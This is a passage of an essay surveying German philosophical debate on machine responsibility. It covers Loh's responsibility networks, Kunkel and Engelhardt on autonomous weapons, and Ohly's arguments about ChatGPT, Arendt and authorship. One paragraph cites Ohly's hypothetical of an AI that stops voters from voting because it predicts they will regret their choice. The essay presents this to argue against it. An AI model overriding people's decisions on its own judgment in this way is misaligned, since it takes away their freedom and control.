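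Loh asks how to distribute responsibility when some of those involved are hardly capable of bearing it. She uses the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser's idea of a "responsibility network", in which everyone involved in an event bears responsibility to the extent that they can communicate, act and judge. In road traffic, the network includes the person in the driver's seat, even if she is not driving, as well as owners, sellers, programmers, driving instructors and the public. The car belongs to the network only as something for which others are responsible, because someone better qualified to bear responsibility is always available. Loh notes that German civil law already works partly like this. An injured person can claim damages from the car's keeper, who may recover them from the manufacturer, who may turn to the software supplier.

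Ohly could accept nearly all of this for today's cars, but he and Loh differ about what might come later. Loh uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between four kinds of autonomy and thinks that machines can have working equivalents of two of them: acting on the weightiest reasons, and behaving in ways that outside factors do not fully determine. She expects setting one's own ends and reflecting on one's own principles to remain human for a long time. But if very complex machines became responsible in a functional sense, people might relate to them as parents do to almost grown-up children and hand over part of the responsibility. Ohly's criterion does not allow such degrees, since either there is a being that learns or there is not. Loh's approach is more practical for courts and engineers, but it risks leaving an injured cyclist with a long list of people who are each a little responsible.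 Loh does insist, however, on finding the actual bearers of responsibility and refuses to blame "the system".

Nicole Kunkel worries about that danger in war. Tretter reports that she replaces the word "autonomous" with "autoregulative" because weapons can neither give themselves moral laws nor reflect on values. She thinks people who call a weapon autonomous may be tempted to leave their responsibility with it, and would then use violence without bearing guilt. She compares this to what the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer called "cheap grace", and concludes that a human being must always remain in control.

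Her conclusion needs more than the premise that weapons cannot be responsible. Wolfgang Engelhardt, a theologian who spent decades in the defence industry, thinks that such weapons may protect civilians better than human soldiers do, and he wants those who demand a ban to prove otherwise. He could agree with Ohly and Kunkel that the weapon contains no agent. Tretter finds his position extremely risky, and shifting the burden of proof seems reckless when the weapons kill people. But the disagreement is about consequences and who must answer for them, so an account of what a machine is will not settle it.

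### After ChatGPT

Ohly's *Ethik für ChatGPT* (2024) is more than twice as long as the 2019 book and no less blunt. According to the publisher, the book argues that AI cannot read, understand or communicate, and that people who compete with machines over texts endanger their ability to communicate and make moral judgements. Ohly still denies that there is anyone in the machine, but he now pays more attention to what people lose when they treat it as a partner.

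His article on Arendt explains why he denies that machines act. For Arendt, action is what people do directly with one another, such as forgiving, and it begins something new. Ohly's example is a supermarket checkout. A machine can take the payment as well as a cashier can, but customer and cashier also recognise each other as free persons. He argues that a language model begins nothing in this sense because its output is an immediate effect of its program and training data. In his view, even an original proof or melody would not count, since Arendt means a beginning among people.

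Ohly also cites ChatGPT's tendency to present opposing positions without endorsing any. This evidence dates quickly, and he does not really need it. He says that the preferences of Delphi, a model that does endorse positions, come from calculation and not from negotiation. By that reasoning, nothing a model writes could count against his claim about action, which makes it as hard to test as the one about shame.

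Ohly's political argument is stronger. He imagines an AI that knows voters will regret their choice in eight months and therefore does not let them vote. Even if the prediction were perfect, the voters would lose their political freedom, because that freedom consists in people granting one another the decision, including the chance to get it wrong. The argument would hold even if the AI could act, since a council of wise people that cancelled the election would commit the same wrong.

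Ohly's essay on ChatGPT and the "death of the author", in the volume by Holischka and colleagues, contains his clearest statement on responsibility. He writes that an AI bears none because it has no personal identity, does not mean what it expresses and does not stand behind its texts. Here identity decides whether an AI is responsible, which learning could not decide in the earlier argument. His example is a student who wants to know whether she can get housing benefit. A well-informed person who tells her she can makes a claim on her agreement and shares responsibility for whether it holds. A language model can produce the same sentence and cite the same regulation without making any claim.

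*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) also denies that chatbots are full communicative agents, but for a different reason. It argues that they adapt to what users write without reflecting on their own norms and reorienting themselves. A later system might be able to do both, whereas Ohly's requirement of personal identity doesn't specify anything engineers could try to build.

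Ohly concedes that the sentence about housing benefit can be valid, provided that readers check it. Roland Barthes, the French critic who proclaimed the death of the author, held that readers decide what a text means. Ohly adapts this idea to machine-written texts. A seminar can discuss an AI-written paper and establish what is right in it, as long as the participants trust each other to be serious. He thinks this fails if they use the AI as a partner in the discussion, because the trust goes only one way. He adds that a chatbot always has the last word and cannot fall silent in agreement.

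In the essay, Ohly also concedes something that is awkward for the 2019 book. He writes that readers cannot help taking a machine's text to mean something and to demand a response, even when they know that nobody is behind it. He calls this a *Widerfahrnis*, something that befalls people without their choosing it, and in his other work such events explain why people speak of God. In the article on Arendt, he adds that because of cloned voices, listeners cannot tell for certain whether a human being is speaking. He advises people to sparingly use technologies that leave them unsure whether there is a person on the other end, and considers meeting face to face the safest. This advice is sensible, but people would hardly need it if they could always tell a person from a machine when they encountered one.
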